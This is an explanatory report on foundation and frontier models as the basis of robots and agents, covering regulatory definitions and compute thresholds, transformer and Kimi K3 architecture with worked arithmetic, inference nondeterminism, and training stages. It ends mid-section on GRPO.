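# Frontier and Foundation Models as the Core of Autonomous Systems

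## What are foundation models and frontier models?

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data at scale that people can adapt to many tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model at or near the highest general capability of its time. Chatbots made these models famous, but developers now also build coding agents, robots and some driving systems around them. Developers used to build such systems by combining several smaller AI components, each with one job.

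A delivery robot has to carry a parcel along a pavement and leave it at the right door. The older design uses three modules in sequence. A perception module, usually a neural network trained on labelled photographs, turns camera images into a list of objects, such as pedestrians, kerbs and doors, and their positions. A planning module searches for a route that keeps a set distance from everything on the list, and a control module converts the route into wheel speeds. Each module is a narrow component, an AI part trained or programmed for one defined function.

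In the newer design, one large model does most of that work. It takes in camera images and a written instruction, say "use the side door unless someone answers at the front", and outputs a proposed next action, such as rolling forward half a metre, turning left or asking a person for help. Nobody wrote a rule about side doors or assigned any part of the model to finding pedestrians.

Both robots are autonomous systems, since they choose and carry out actions over time without a person approving each one. The newer robot also contains an agent, meaning a model that runs in a loop: it reads its situation, chooses an action, sees the result and continues. A scaffold is the ordinary software around the model that gives it tools, memory, permissions and instructions. The robot's scaffold might cap its speed or block any action that would take it into the road. *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, Sexton's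 2026 memo for the think tank Third Way, uses the industry's other word for a scaffold, "harness". How the model itself responds to an image depends on its weights, the numbers set during training. A large model has many billions of them.

The choice of design matters for assurance, the work of giving justified confidence that a system will behave acceptably in its intended use. With the modular robot, an engineer can specify what the pedestrian detector must do and test it on thousands of labelled pictures. If the robot hits someone, the engineer can check whether the detector missed the person or the planner chose a bad route. The detector is also a neural network, and nobody can read its weights as a set of rules, but it has a defined function and an output that people can check, which the single large model does not have by default.

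### The Stanford definition

The term "foundation model" comes from a large group at Stanford University. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021) defines it as any model "trained on broad data (generally using self-supervision at scale)" that developers can adapt to a wide range of tasks. In self-supervision, the training task comes from the data itself, with no human labels. For example, software hides a word in a sentence such as "I like ___ sprouts", the model predicts the word, and the software adjusts the model's weights according to the error.

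The Stanford group pointed out in 2021 that the technology behind foundation models, neural networks and self-supervised learning, had existed for decades. The change was in scale, which required better hardware, far more data, and the Transformer, a network design that makes good use of that hardware. The group considered the name "general-purpose model" but rejected it because it hid the fact that these models are unfinished and must be adapted before they can do a particular job.

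The report sums up the significance of these models in two words. One is *emergence*: the behaviour of the system comes out of training, and nobody constructs it explicitly. In early machine learning, the method for doing a task emerged from examples. With deep learning, so did the features that the method relied on, such as edges and textures in a picture. In foundation models whole functions emerge. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion weights against its predecessor's 1.5 billion, could take on a new task from a written description alone, which its developers had neither trained it to do nor expected. (Whether such abilities arrive suddenly as models grow is a separate dispute.)

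Foundation models also lead to *homogenization*, in which many applications rely on the same components. Machine learning let applications share a learning algorithm, deep learning let them share a network design, and foundation models let them share the model itself. By 2021, almost every leading language system was adapted from one of a few models. An improvement or defect in a shared model carries over to the applications built on it. If a delivery robot, a warehouse arm and a coding agent all use the same model, the three companies that make them can each test their own product carefully and all miss the same flaw.

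The Stanford definition does not specify how broad "broad data" must be, so lawmakers have had to write their own criteria. California requires that a model be trained on a broad data set, designed for "generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. According to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026), European guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it generates text, images or video. A model that outputs only robot movement would not obviously meet that test, however broad its training.

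### Where "frontier" came from

In July 2023, a group of researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies chose the term "frontier AI" for the models they thought governments should regulate. The original definition, in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), covers highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or evading human control.

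The definition left out narrow models, even dangerous ones. One of the paper's examples is a drug-discovery system that identified more than 40,000 candidates when researchers set it to look for toxic molecules. That harm is foreseeable, so a targeted rule can deal with it. A foundation model's own developers may not foresee its dangers, which is also why the definition covers models that *could* have dangerous capabilities. The authors did not think that any model then on the market had such capabilities. Several of them later wrote in Lawfare that the term refers to models that are both "at the frontier in terms of their capabilities" and potentially dangerous.

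Most later uses of the term keep the part of the definition about how a model compares with others and drop the part about danger. Within three weeks of the 2023 paper, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which defines the term purely by performance. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) extends "frontier AI" to models that lead in a specialised domain, which the 2023 paper had excluded, and to the agents and robots built on them. That may suit a survey of risks, but for judging an autonomous system it seems better to apply "frontier" only to the model, because the same model can run inside a carefully designed scaffold or a recklessly designed one.

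### Three ways to draw the line

The "frontier" label matters legally because developers of models that carry it must publish safety plans and report incidents. Lawmakers and industry have tried assigning it by a model's capability relative to other models, by the amount of compute used to train it, and by official designation.

Defining frontier models by relative capability comes closest to what people mean by "frontier". The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, judged by benchmarks or by tests for high-risk abilities. The Forum chose the 12-month period to include more developers than the one or two in the lead. A model therefore keeps the label until a better one has been in wide use for a year. This definition includes strong models however little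 they cost to train, and its standard rises as the field advances. But a developer can apply it only once the model exists, and the result depends on the choice of benchmarks. A model can also lose the label after competitors overtake it, even though any dangerous abilities it has, such as helping someone make a weapon, remain.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is a practical basis for rules because developers plan it in advance, so they know before they start whether a rule will apply, and outsiders can check it. Anderljung and colleagues suggested a threshold of 10^26 operations, a training run that would have cost roughly $100 million or more at 2023 prices. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, used the same number.

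Under California law, a foundation model now counts as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, according to the copy of the statute in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53*, 2025). New York has adopted the same threshold. The European Union's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25, and the term in its AI Act is general-purpose models "with systemic risk" rather than "frontier" models.

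*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a comparison of these definitions, describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk. A fixed compute threshold becomes less accurate as better algorithms let developers train highly capable models below it and bigger budgets push more ordinary models above it. Rijo reports that the research group Epoch AI had counted 33 models at or above the European threshold by June 2025, and Sexton cites a projection of 239 models above the Californian one by 2030, too many for all of them to be at the frontier.

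An early version of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered models above a compute threshold and any other model trained with enough compute to make it likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. SB 53 has no such clause. According to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, amendments excluded models below the compute threshold and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definitions by regulation. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must send the legislature recommendations each year, starting by January 2027. The statute states that models "behind the frontier" may one day pose significant catastrophic risk.

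Official designation adds human judgment to the compute threshold. In the text of the AI Act in force, which the European Commission's *Article 51* page gives as consolidated in July 2026, passing 10^25 operations creates only a presumption that a model has "high impact capabilities". Developers may contest the classification, according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The criteria it must weigh, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13*, include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the data, the compute, benchmark results and the number of users. The Commission can also change the threshold. In its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, officials present 10^25 as an initial figure and expect that the group of covered models may change. This is the most flexible of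 the arrangements, but it depends on the Commission identifying the right models in time.

The United States federal government has its own version, which is much less transparent. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers participate voluntarily. The White House finalised the framework in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models it covers among the unknowns. A hacking test will presumably identify the best coding models, but there is no reason to expect it to identify a model that is unusually good at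 operating machinery.

All three approaches have difficulty accounting for gains made after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, including a developer's further training of an existing foundation model. On paper, this addresses a loophole that worried Anderljung and colleagues, in which one company releases a model just under the threshold and another trains it further. But a count of training operations doesn't measure what a model gains from a better scaffold, new tools, or more computing time for each answer. A capability test can measure those gains, but only if the testers use a scaffold as good as the one customers will build.

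Distillation causes a different problem. A developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, giving it much of the large model's ability with a fraction of the compute. This is useful for robots because a small model can run on the robot's own computer. Under European guidelines, officials add the original model's compute when deciding whether a distilled model is general-purpose, according to Technology's Legal Edge. California's definition does not mention distillation.

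### How fast the label expires

In mid-May 2026, Sexton listed seven frontier models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. By December, the strongest public models were Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. The leading open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download, was Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot.

The gap between open-weight and proprietary models is one way to measure the pace of progress in days. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the date each major open-weight model became downloadable. He then counted back to the first day a publicly available proprietary model had matched or beaten its score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. Several flagship open-weight releases since 2024 arrived roughly two to six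 months behind. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130.

| Model | Weights | Score, 3 December 2026 | Days since a proprietary model first reached that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Proprietary | 368 | Current leader |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 337 | 93 |
| Amazon Ergo | Open | 323 | 177 |

Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on November 4, and it grew to 93 only because a month passed. In early June, Claude Fable 5 became the first proprietary model to reach Ergo's score of 323, so within four weeks of Sexton's list it had overtaken every proprietary model on the list on this index.

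These scores come from only one index, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached them earlier with models they kept private, so the open-weight models could be further behind the frontier than the index shows. Still, both open-weight leaders are well within the Frontier Model Forum's 12-month limit on this index, so they count as frontier models under the Forum's definition if the index is used as the benchmark. Anyone can download them, retrain them and put them in a robot.

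A model's weights do not change when it stops being called a frontier model. If a company built a product on a frontier model in June and has not updated it, the product still runs on the same model in December, with the same faults. The company's June tests are still good evidence about that model, but they are evidence about a newer model only to the extent that someone has shown that the two behave alike.

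## How does the transformer inside them work?

Nearly every current foundation model is a transformer or a close variant of one. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for translating between languages. Most translation networks at the time were recurrent, meaning they processed a sentence one position at a time, and each step depended on the result of the one before. A transformer processes every position of a training sentence at once, which suits graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. The larger of the paper's two models beat the best earlier English-to-German systems after three and a half days of training on eight GPUs. Its training took about 2.3 × 10^19 operations, roughly a four-millionth of California's threshold for a frontier model.

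The original 2017 transformer had an encoder, which processed the source sentence, and a decoder, which wrote the translation. Most language models since then have kept only the decoder, which predicts each piece of text from what comes before it.

### From an instruction to the next token

Suppose the delivery robot's model receives the instruction "use the side door". Software first cuts the text into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Kimi K3, the open-weight model that Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens, according to its model card.

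The network then looks up each token's vector, a list of numbers learned in training. Each vector had 512 numbers in the standard 2017 model and has 7,168 in K3. At this point, "door" has the same vector in every sentence.

The vectors pass through a stack of layers, six in the original decoder and 93 in K3. Each layer has an attention step and a feed-forward step. Attention moves information between positions, so the vector for "door" can take in the fact that this is the side door. The feed-forward network then changes each vector separately, without using the others. In the 2017 paper its formula is

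FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

where x is the vector and W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are weights. The network expands 512 numbers into 2,048, replaces every negative number with zero, and shrinks the result back to 512. Without the zeros, the two multiplications would amount to a single one, and the extra weights would add nothing. Both steps add their result to the vector they received, so information from early layers can reach later ones.

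After the last layer, the network multiplies the vector at the final position by another matrix to get one score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again. In the simplest arrangement, generating a 1,000-token answer requires running the whole network 1,000 times.

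This process is all ordinary arithmetic, and anyone with the weights can record every number in it, but the numbers have no labels to show what they represent.

### Attention by hand

The attention formula from the 2017 paper is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

For each token, the layer multiplies the token's vector by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value. Q, K and V are tables of these vectors with one row per token. Kᵀ is K with its rows and columns swapped, so QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key. A dot product is the sum of the products of matching numbers in two vectors, and it is large when the vectors are long and point the same way. d is the number of entries in each query and key. Softmax turns each row of scores into weights that add up to 1, and multiplying by V gives a weighted average of the values.

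Here are three tokens with made-up vectors of length two, so d = 2.

| Token | Query | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| use | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| side | (0, 1) | (2, 0) | (0, 1) |
| door | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

The query for "door" is (2, 0). Its dot product with the key for "use" is 2×0 + 0×1 = 0. With "side" it is 2×2 + 0×0 = 4, and with "door" itself it is 2×1 + 0×1 = 2. Dividing by √2, about 1.414, gives 0, 2.83 and 1.41. Raising e to those powers gives 1, 16.92 and 4.11, which add up to 22.03, so the weights are 0.045, 0.768 and 0.187. The output for "door" is

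0.045 × (1, 0) + 0.768 × (0, 1) + 0.187 × (1, 1) = (0.232, 0.955)

More than three quarters of the weight is on "side", so the new vector for "door" consists mostly of information from that word.

A model that learns to predict the next token must not have access to later tokens. The layer therefore sets their scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. "Use" can attend only to itself, so its output is its own value, (1, 0). "Side" can attend only to "use" and itself, with weights of 0.670 and 0.330, and its output is (0.670, 0.330).

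Dividing by √d keeps the scores in a workable range. If the numbers in a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. Without the division, scores for vectors of length 128 would typically differ by 11 or more, and a gap of 11 gives one token about 60,000 times the weight of another. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such large gaps stall training, because small changes to the model's parameters then barely affect the output.

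One set of weights can express only one pattern of relevance, so each layer runs several copies of attention, called heads, in parallel and combines their outputs. The 2017 model had eight heads per layer and K3 has 96. Apart from the masking of later tokens, nothing in the formula depends on word order, so the original transformer added a position code, made from sine and cosine waves, to each token vector.

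"Attention Is All You Need" mentions, as a possible side benefit, that people could inspect the attention weights to understand a model, and many heads did seem to follow grammatical structure. From a weight of 0.768, an engineer can see where one head in one layer got its information, but not what the remaining layers do with it.

### Why images, sound and actions fit in the same network

The attention formula works on any sequence of vectors of the right length, whether or not they represent words, so adding a new kind of input mainly means converting it into such vectors. In K3, a separate vision encoder with 401 million weights turns an image into vectors, and a small network called a projector converts those to the form the main network uses. The resulting vectors go in the same sequence as the text, so a head can compute a dot product between the query for "door" and the key for a patch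 of the image just as it does for two words.

Sound works in the same way. *Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) tested one type of attention layer both on language and on continuing a repeating audio waveform. Actions can be outputs as well as inputs if developers divide a robot's movements into a fixed set of codes and give each code a place in the vocabulary. The network then assigns a probability to "turn left ten degrees" as it does to a word.

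A shared format does not mean a model handles every kind of data equally well. The main network receives an image only through the vision encoder, so if the encoder misses a glass door, the network cannot recover that detail from the image. Many models also accept more kinds of data than they produce. The Hugging Face page for K3's successor, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists it as an "Image-Text-to-Text" model, so a robot built on it would need a scaffold that converts text output into motor commands.

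### Inside Kimi K3

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have not published the designs of their leading models. K3 is the best available substitute for study because anyone can get its weights and configuration. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* ranked K3's overall performance at its July launch behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and ahead of the other models in the company's tests. Outsiders can't tell how much of the gap between K3 and the two leaders came from design and how much from data or training.

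K3 has 2.8 trillion weights but uses only about 104 billion of them, or 3.7 per cent, for each token. It uses a design called mixture-of-experts. In each layer of an ordinary transformer, every token goes through the same feed-forward network, so adding weights increases the computation per token. A mixture-of-experts layer has many smaller feed-forward networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them.

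K3 has such experts in 92 of its 93 layers. *Kimi K3*, a walkthrough from the developers of SGLang, a program for running large models, describes how each layer routes tokens to them. A small router scores each of 896 experts using the token's full vector. The 16 highest-scoring experts then process the token, along with two shared experts that process every token, and the layer combines their outputs. The 16 selected experts work on a shortened vector of 3,584 numbers, which halves both their size and the amount of data the GPUs have to exchange.

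Almost all of K3's weights are in these experts. Going by the dimensions on the model card, each expert has about 33 million weights, so the 896 experts in each of 92 layers have about 2.7 trillion in total. The design saves computation, but the hardware must still hold every expert because the next token may need different ones. At four bits per weight, the model takes at least 1.4 terabytes. A small delivery robot would realistically have to reach K3 over a network or use a smaller model distilled from it.

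Despite the name, nobody assigns an expert a subject or a function. Training adjusts the router and the experts together, and engineers have no specification against which to test any division of labour that results. Testers also cannot try every route through the network, because the router chooses 16 of 896 experts afresh in every layer, and each choice has about 7 × 10^33 possibilities.

K3 also changes the connections between layers. In the standard design, each layer adds to one running vector, and by layer 90 the contributions of the early layers are hard to separate from the rest. K3 keeps summaries of eight blocks of layers, and each layer takes a weighted mixture of the original token vector, the summaries of earlier blocks and the output so far from its own block. Raschka reports in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that these "attention residuals" improve results slightly but consistently,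 with about 4 per cent overhead in training and 2 per cent in use.

### Linear attention as a running memory

To process each new token, full attention needs the keys and values of all the earlier ones. The software stores them in the KV cache, which grows with every token. The total computation grows faster than the cache, because a sequence of N tokens needs about N²/2 dot products per head in each layer, or 500 billion for a million tokens. Agents reach such lengths much sooner than chatbots because every file they open and every result they get back adds tokens to the sequence.

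K3 accepts up to 1,048,576 tokens, and it can afford to because only 24 of its 93 layers use full attention. The other 69 use linear attention, which replaces the growing cache with one matrix of fixed size, S. For each new token the layer multiplies every number in the key by every number in the value, which gives a small grid written kvᵀ, and adds the grid to S. To read the memory, it multiplies S by a query:

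S = k₁v₁ᵀ + k₂v₂ᵀ + …  and  output = Sᵀq

After the three tokens from the worked example, S has the rows (1, 3) and (2, 1). Reading it with the query for "door" gives (2, 6), whereas full attention gave (0.232, 0.955). The scales differ because this calculation has no softmax, but in both results the second number, which comes mainly from "side", is several times larger than the first. S holds four numbers in this example, however many tokens it processes. In K3, S is a 128-by-128 matrix for each head.

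The drawback is that S does not store tokens separately. If two keys point in similar directions, reading with one also returns part of what the layer stored under the other. A 128-dimensional space has at most 128 mutually perpendicular directions, so some interference is unavoidable across a million tokens.

SGLang gives the example of a text in which a man lives in Beijing and later moves to Shanghai. If the layer simply adds each new entry, S contains both cities and a later query returns a blend. K3's version, Kimi Delta Attention, first reads what S already returns for the current key and then writes only a correction. For a key of length 1, the new reading is

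(1 − β) × old value + β × new value

where β is a number between 0 and 1 that the network calculates for each token. If the old value is 1 and the new one is 4, plain addition gives 5. The correction gives 4 when β is 1, and 2.5 when β is 0.5.

The layer also shrinks the existing contents of S before each write, by a separate factor for each of the 128 rows, so that old information fades. With both changes, the update for each token is

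S_new = (I − βkkᵀ) Diag(α) S_old + βkvᵀ

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and Diag(α) applies the shrinking factors. The fading also gives K3 its sense of order. Older entries have gone through more rounds of shrinking, so the model needs no separate code for position.

A single layer of this kind is limited in what it can track. Siems and colleagues studied tasks in which each input changes a hidden state, such as working out the final order of several objects after a series of swaps. They showed that the standard shrinking factors, which are never negative, prevent a single update from performing a rotation, an operation that makes such tasks much easier. Allowing factors down to −1 and β up to 2 removed this restriction, and the modified layers performed best of those tested on sequences longer than those in training. The change made little difference on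 ordinary language, where a modified model with 1.3 billion weights roughly matched standard Kimi Delta Attention and outperformed a plain transformer. This is encouraging for linear attention, although K3 is about 2,000 times larger than the models in that test.

### The memory bill at one million tokens

Figures from the people who run K3 allow a direct comparison of the designs. According to SGLang, a full-attention layer in K3 compresses the keys and values to about 1.1 kilobytes per token, compared with 48 kilobytes uncompressed. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* puts the linear memory at 64 kilobytes per head, or about 6.3 megabytes per layer, however long the text is. The table scales these numbers to a 93-layer model.

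| Attention used in the 93 layers | Memory for one request of a million tokens |
|---|---|
| Full attention, uncompressed | About 4,500 GB |
| Full attention, compressed | About 105 GB |
| K3's mixture of 24 full (compressed) and 69 linear | About 27 GB |
| Linear attention only | About 0.6 GB |

K3's 69 linear layers account for only about 0.43 GB of its 27 GB. For texts shorter than about 5,500 tokens, however, a compressed full-attention layer takes less memory than a linear one.

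Moonshot could have cut the total much further by dropping full attention, but the full-attention layers keep a separate entry for every token, which matters when one old detail is decisive. If an agent's instructions begin with "never enter the yard at number 12", that line could blur or fade in the linear layers over a long shift, while a full-attention layer can still use it directly. Other developers have settled on a similar compromise. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) compares seven models from 2026 that mix the two types and finds a median share of one quarter for full attention, compared with 26 per cent in K3.

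In K3.1 Pro, which followed in the autumn, Moonshot kept the 69 linear layers and replaced the 24 full-attention layers with sparse attention. As Raschka explains, a learned component called an indexer selects up to 2,048 positions for each query, and the layer attends only to those. With a full context, that is one position in 512. This saves a great deal of computation, but the system still has to store the keys and values for every token because the next query may need tokens that this one skipped.

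It also creates a new way for an agent to miss an instruction. Even if the line about the yard is in the context and intact in memory, the 24 sparse layers will not use it at a given step if the indexer selects other positions. That may be rare in practice, but it is a reason to repeat long-context tests on K3.1 Pro even if K3 passed them. The two models have the same number of layers but retrieve old information differently.

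### Why the same prompt can give different outputs

The most familiar reason a model can give different outputs for the same input is that the software normally draws the next token at random, deliberately, according to the network's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. The software divides all the scores by it before the softmax. For example, if a robot's model gives "left" a probability of 0.7, "forward" 0.2 and "ask" 0.1 at temperature 1, these become about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02 at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0, by convention, the software always takes the most probable token.

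Developers often leave some randomness in how a model chooses tokens. Moonshot AI ran all of K3's published benchmarks at temperature 1, and averaged many of the image results over three runs. In a chatbot, a different choice of tokens usually just changes the phrasing, but an agent acts on its output, and each action changes what it has to deal with next, so two runs can end very differently. A model that takes its preferred option 99 per cent of the time has about a 37 per cent chance of doing so 100 times in a row, if each choice is independent.

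Even with the temperature set to 0, which should make the output repeatable, a model often gives different outputs for the same input because of rounding. Computers store the numbers in the model's calculations with limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the result. For example, (10^20 + 0.1) − 10^20 gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while (10^20 − 10^20) + 0.1 gives 0.1.

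In September 2025, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that parallel hardware is mostly not the cause of nondeterminism in language models. Many engineers had thought it was, because a GPU's cores could finish in an unpredictable order and so add up their results in a different order each time. But running a language model normally involves no operation whose result depends on which core finishes first, and the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on the same data, gave the same result down to the last bit.

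The number of requests that the server handles together, called the batch size, does vary. With a large batch, each core can compute a whole sum by itself. With a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the software splits a long sum between several cores and adds the parts, which changes the rounding. A user's output can therefore depend on how busy the server is, even though no information passes from one user's request to another's.

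To measure the effect, the researchers gave Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. They got 80 different answers, which all began with the same 102 tokens. The answers first differed at the 103rd token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". After the researchers rewrote the software so that the order of addition no longer depended on batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the repeatable version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

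A robot that runs the model on its own computer and handles one request at a time should largely avoid this problem, since its batch size never changes. If a robot calls a shared cloud service, its choice at a junction could depend on how many other customers are using the service at that moment, and an investigator who replays the same camera images after an accident could get a different action. The fix would help the investigator by making the model's answers repeatable, but only on the same hardware and software versions, and it doesn't affect whether the answers are right.

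Serving software can also change a model's behaviour without any randomness, and LMSYS found an example while preparing to run K3. To save time, a small draft model proposes several tokens at once and K3 checks them together. When K3 rejects some of them, the software has to return the linear memory, S, to its state after the last accepted token. It cannot reverse the updates to S, so it starts from a saved copy and replays the accepted tokens. An early version recalculated the shrinking factors during the replay with a slightly different formula. Every output looked correct, but the memory drifted further and further from its correct value. The engineers fixed this by reusing the factors from the original calculation, and the replayed memory then matched the original exactly. Inspecting K3's weights would not have exposed the fault, which was entirely in the serving software.

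## How does training turn text prediction into action?

An untrained transformer has random weights and outputs gibberish. Developers adjust the weights in stages until the model can carry out tasks. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Post-training uses demonstrations, preferences and rewards to shape how the model responds and acts.

The leading companies publish little about how they train models to act. *K2-Horizon* (2026) gives a much fuller account. It covers six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which released the training data, code and intermediate versions along with the weights. The largest model has about 375 billion weights and went through four main stages of training.

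| Stage | Training material | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature | 15.1 trillion tokens |
| Mid-training | Longer and more carefully chosen documents, plus records of agents at work | About 1.9 trillion tokens |
| Reinforcement learning | The model's own attempts at tasks | 4.7 days |
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | Records of other models doing tasks | 330 billion tokens, 8.6 days |

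Many developers fine-tune on demonstrations before reinforcement learning, and some do both more than once.

### Pretraining

In pretraining, the software shows the model some text, compares its prediction for each next token with the real one, and computes a loss, which measures the error. For a text of T tokens, the loss is

L = −(1/T) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the text is "leave the parcel at the side door". After "side", the model gives "door" a probability of 0.5, "gate" 0.3 and "window" 0.2. The loss for this token is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. If "door" had got 0.9, the loss would have been 0.11, and at 0.01 it would have been 4.6.

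To reduce the loss, training raises the correct token's score (the number that goes into the softmax) in proportion to 1 minus its probability, and lowers each other token's score in proportion to that token's probability. With a step size of 1, the score for "door" goes up by 0.5, "gate" goes down by 0.3 and "window" by 0.2. The probabilities become 0.68, 0.18 and 0.14, and the loss falls to 0.38. Real training can only change the scores indirectly, by calculating how much each weight contributed to them and changing all the weights very slightly.

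Guessing "door" after "side" takes little more than word statistics, but other tokens are harder. Predicting what a program printed is easier if the model can work out what the program does. Comparing the two figures helps it finish "the parcel weighs 3 kg and the drone can lift 2 kg, so the drone". K2-Horizon's largest model could not just memorise the answers, because it was pretrained on about 40 tokens of text for every weight. A general method that works for thousands of sentences reduces the loss more than storing a few of them would.

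In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of Othello moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They could read the position of the discs from the network's internal numbers. When they edited those numbers to flip a disc, the network's predictions mostly changed to moves that were legal on the edited board.

The training loss only measures how well the model predicts what people write, so predicting a common mistake counts as correct when the text contains it. Text also leaves out much that a robot needs to know, such as how a loaded wheel behaves on a wet kerb.

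### Learning from the prompt

A pretrained model can pick up a task from its prompt without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning, and GPT-3 made it famous. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) tested GPT-3 on three-digit addition. The model got 34 per cent of the problems right with no worked examples in the prompt, 66 per cent with one and 80 per cent with 50. To check for memorisation, the researchers searched the training data for 2,000 of the addition problems and found only 17. The method GPT-3 had picked up was incomplete, though, since it got only 9 per cent of five-digit sums right even with examples.

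Pretraining plausibly produces this ability because ordinary text is full of lists, tables and repeated formats, where the best way to predict the next entry is to work out the pattern in the earlier ones. Attention lets the model use the earlier entries at every step.

Autonomous systems rely on this constantly. A scaffold can describe a new tool in the prompt, and the model can often use it straight away. But the model's behaviour then depends on exactly what the scaffold puts in the prompt. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 with its earlier reasoning kept in the context, and warns that output quality may become "highly unstable" if a scaffold doesn't pass all of that reasoning back.

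### Demonstrations and preferences

A model that has only been pretrained may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. The simplest fix is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect examples of good responses and train the model to predict them with the same loss as in pretraining.

K2-Horizon shows how directly demonstrations can determine an agent's habits. It reports tests of successive versions of its largest model on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where an agent operates a live terminal. After mid-training, the model often handled slow commands badly, sending interrupt or kill commands for at least five turns in a row in 12.9 per cent of trials. Reinforcement learning, which included no practice with this kind of terminal, hardly changed that figure (11.6 per cent), but fine-tuning on new demonstrations brought it below 1 per cent. In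 those demonstrations, the agent waited in 70 per cent of the turns after the screen had stopped changing. In the most closely related mid-training data, it waited in none of the 446 such turns.

The demonstrations came mainly from two other models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Training on another model's demonstrations can pass on its habits even when the two models don't share weights, which is another route to the homogenization that Bommasani and colleagues described.

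For many tasks, it is easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one. Developers therefore collect comparisons and train a second network, called a reward model, to give each answer a score r. The usual formula for the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the reward model scores answer A at 2 and answer B at 1, it predicts a 0.73 probability that a person will prefer A. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the human comparisons, then adjusts the language model to produce answers that score highly. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI used this method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Human raters preferred answers from their model with 1.3 billion weights to answers from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

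An AI model can also make the comparisons. In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues wrote a list of principles and had a model judge which of two answers followed them better. These judgments replaced human labels about harmfulness. The principles affected the trained model only through the examples and judgments a model produced from them, so any misreading of a principle went into the training data.

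### One policy update

In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task and training makes the better ones more likely. A learned reward model can score these attempts, but software can check some results directly, for example by running tests on a program or comparing a number with the known answer. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such verifiable rewards are one reason reinforcement learning became central to reasoning models like OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

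DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, used a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. "Policy" is the field's word for a model that chooses actions. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt gets a reward r. The method then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

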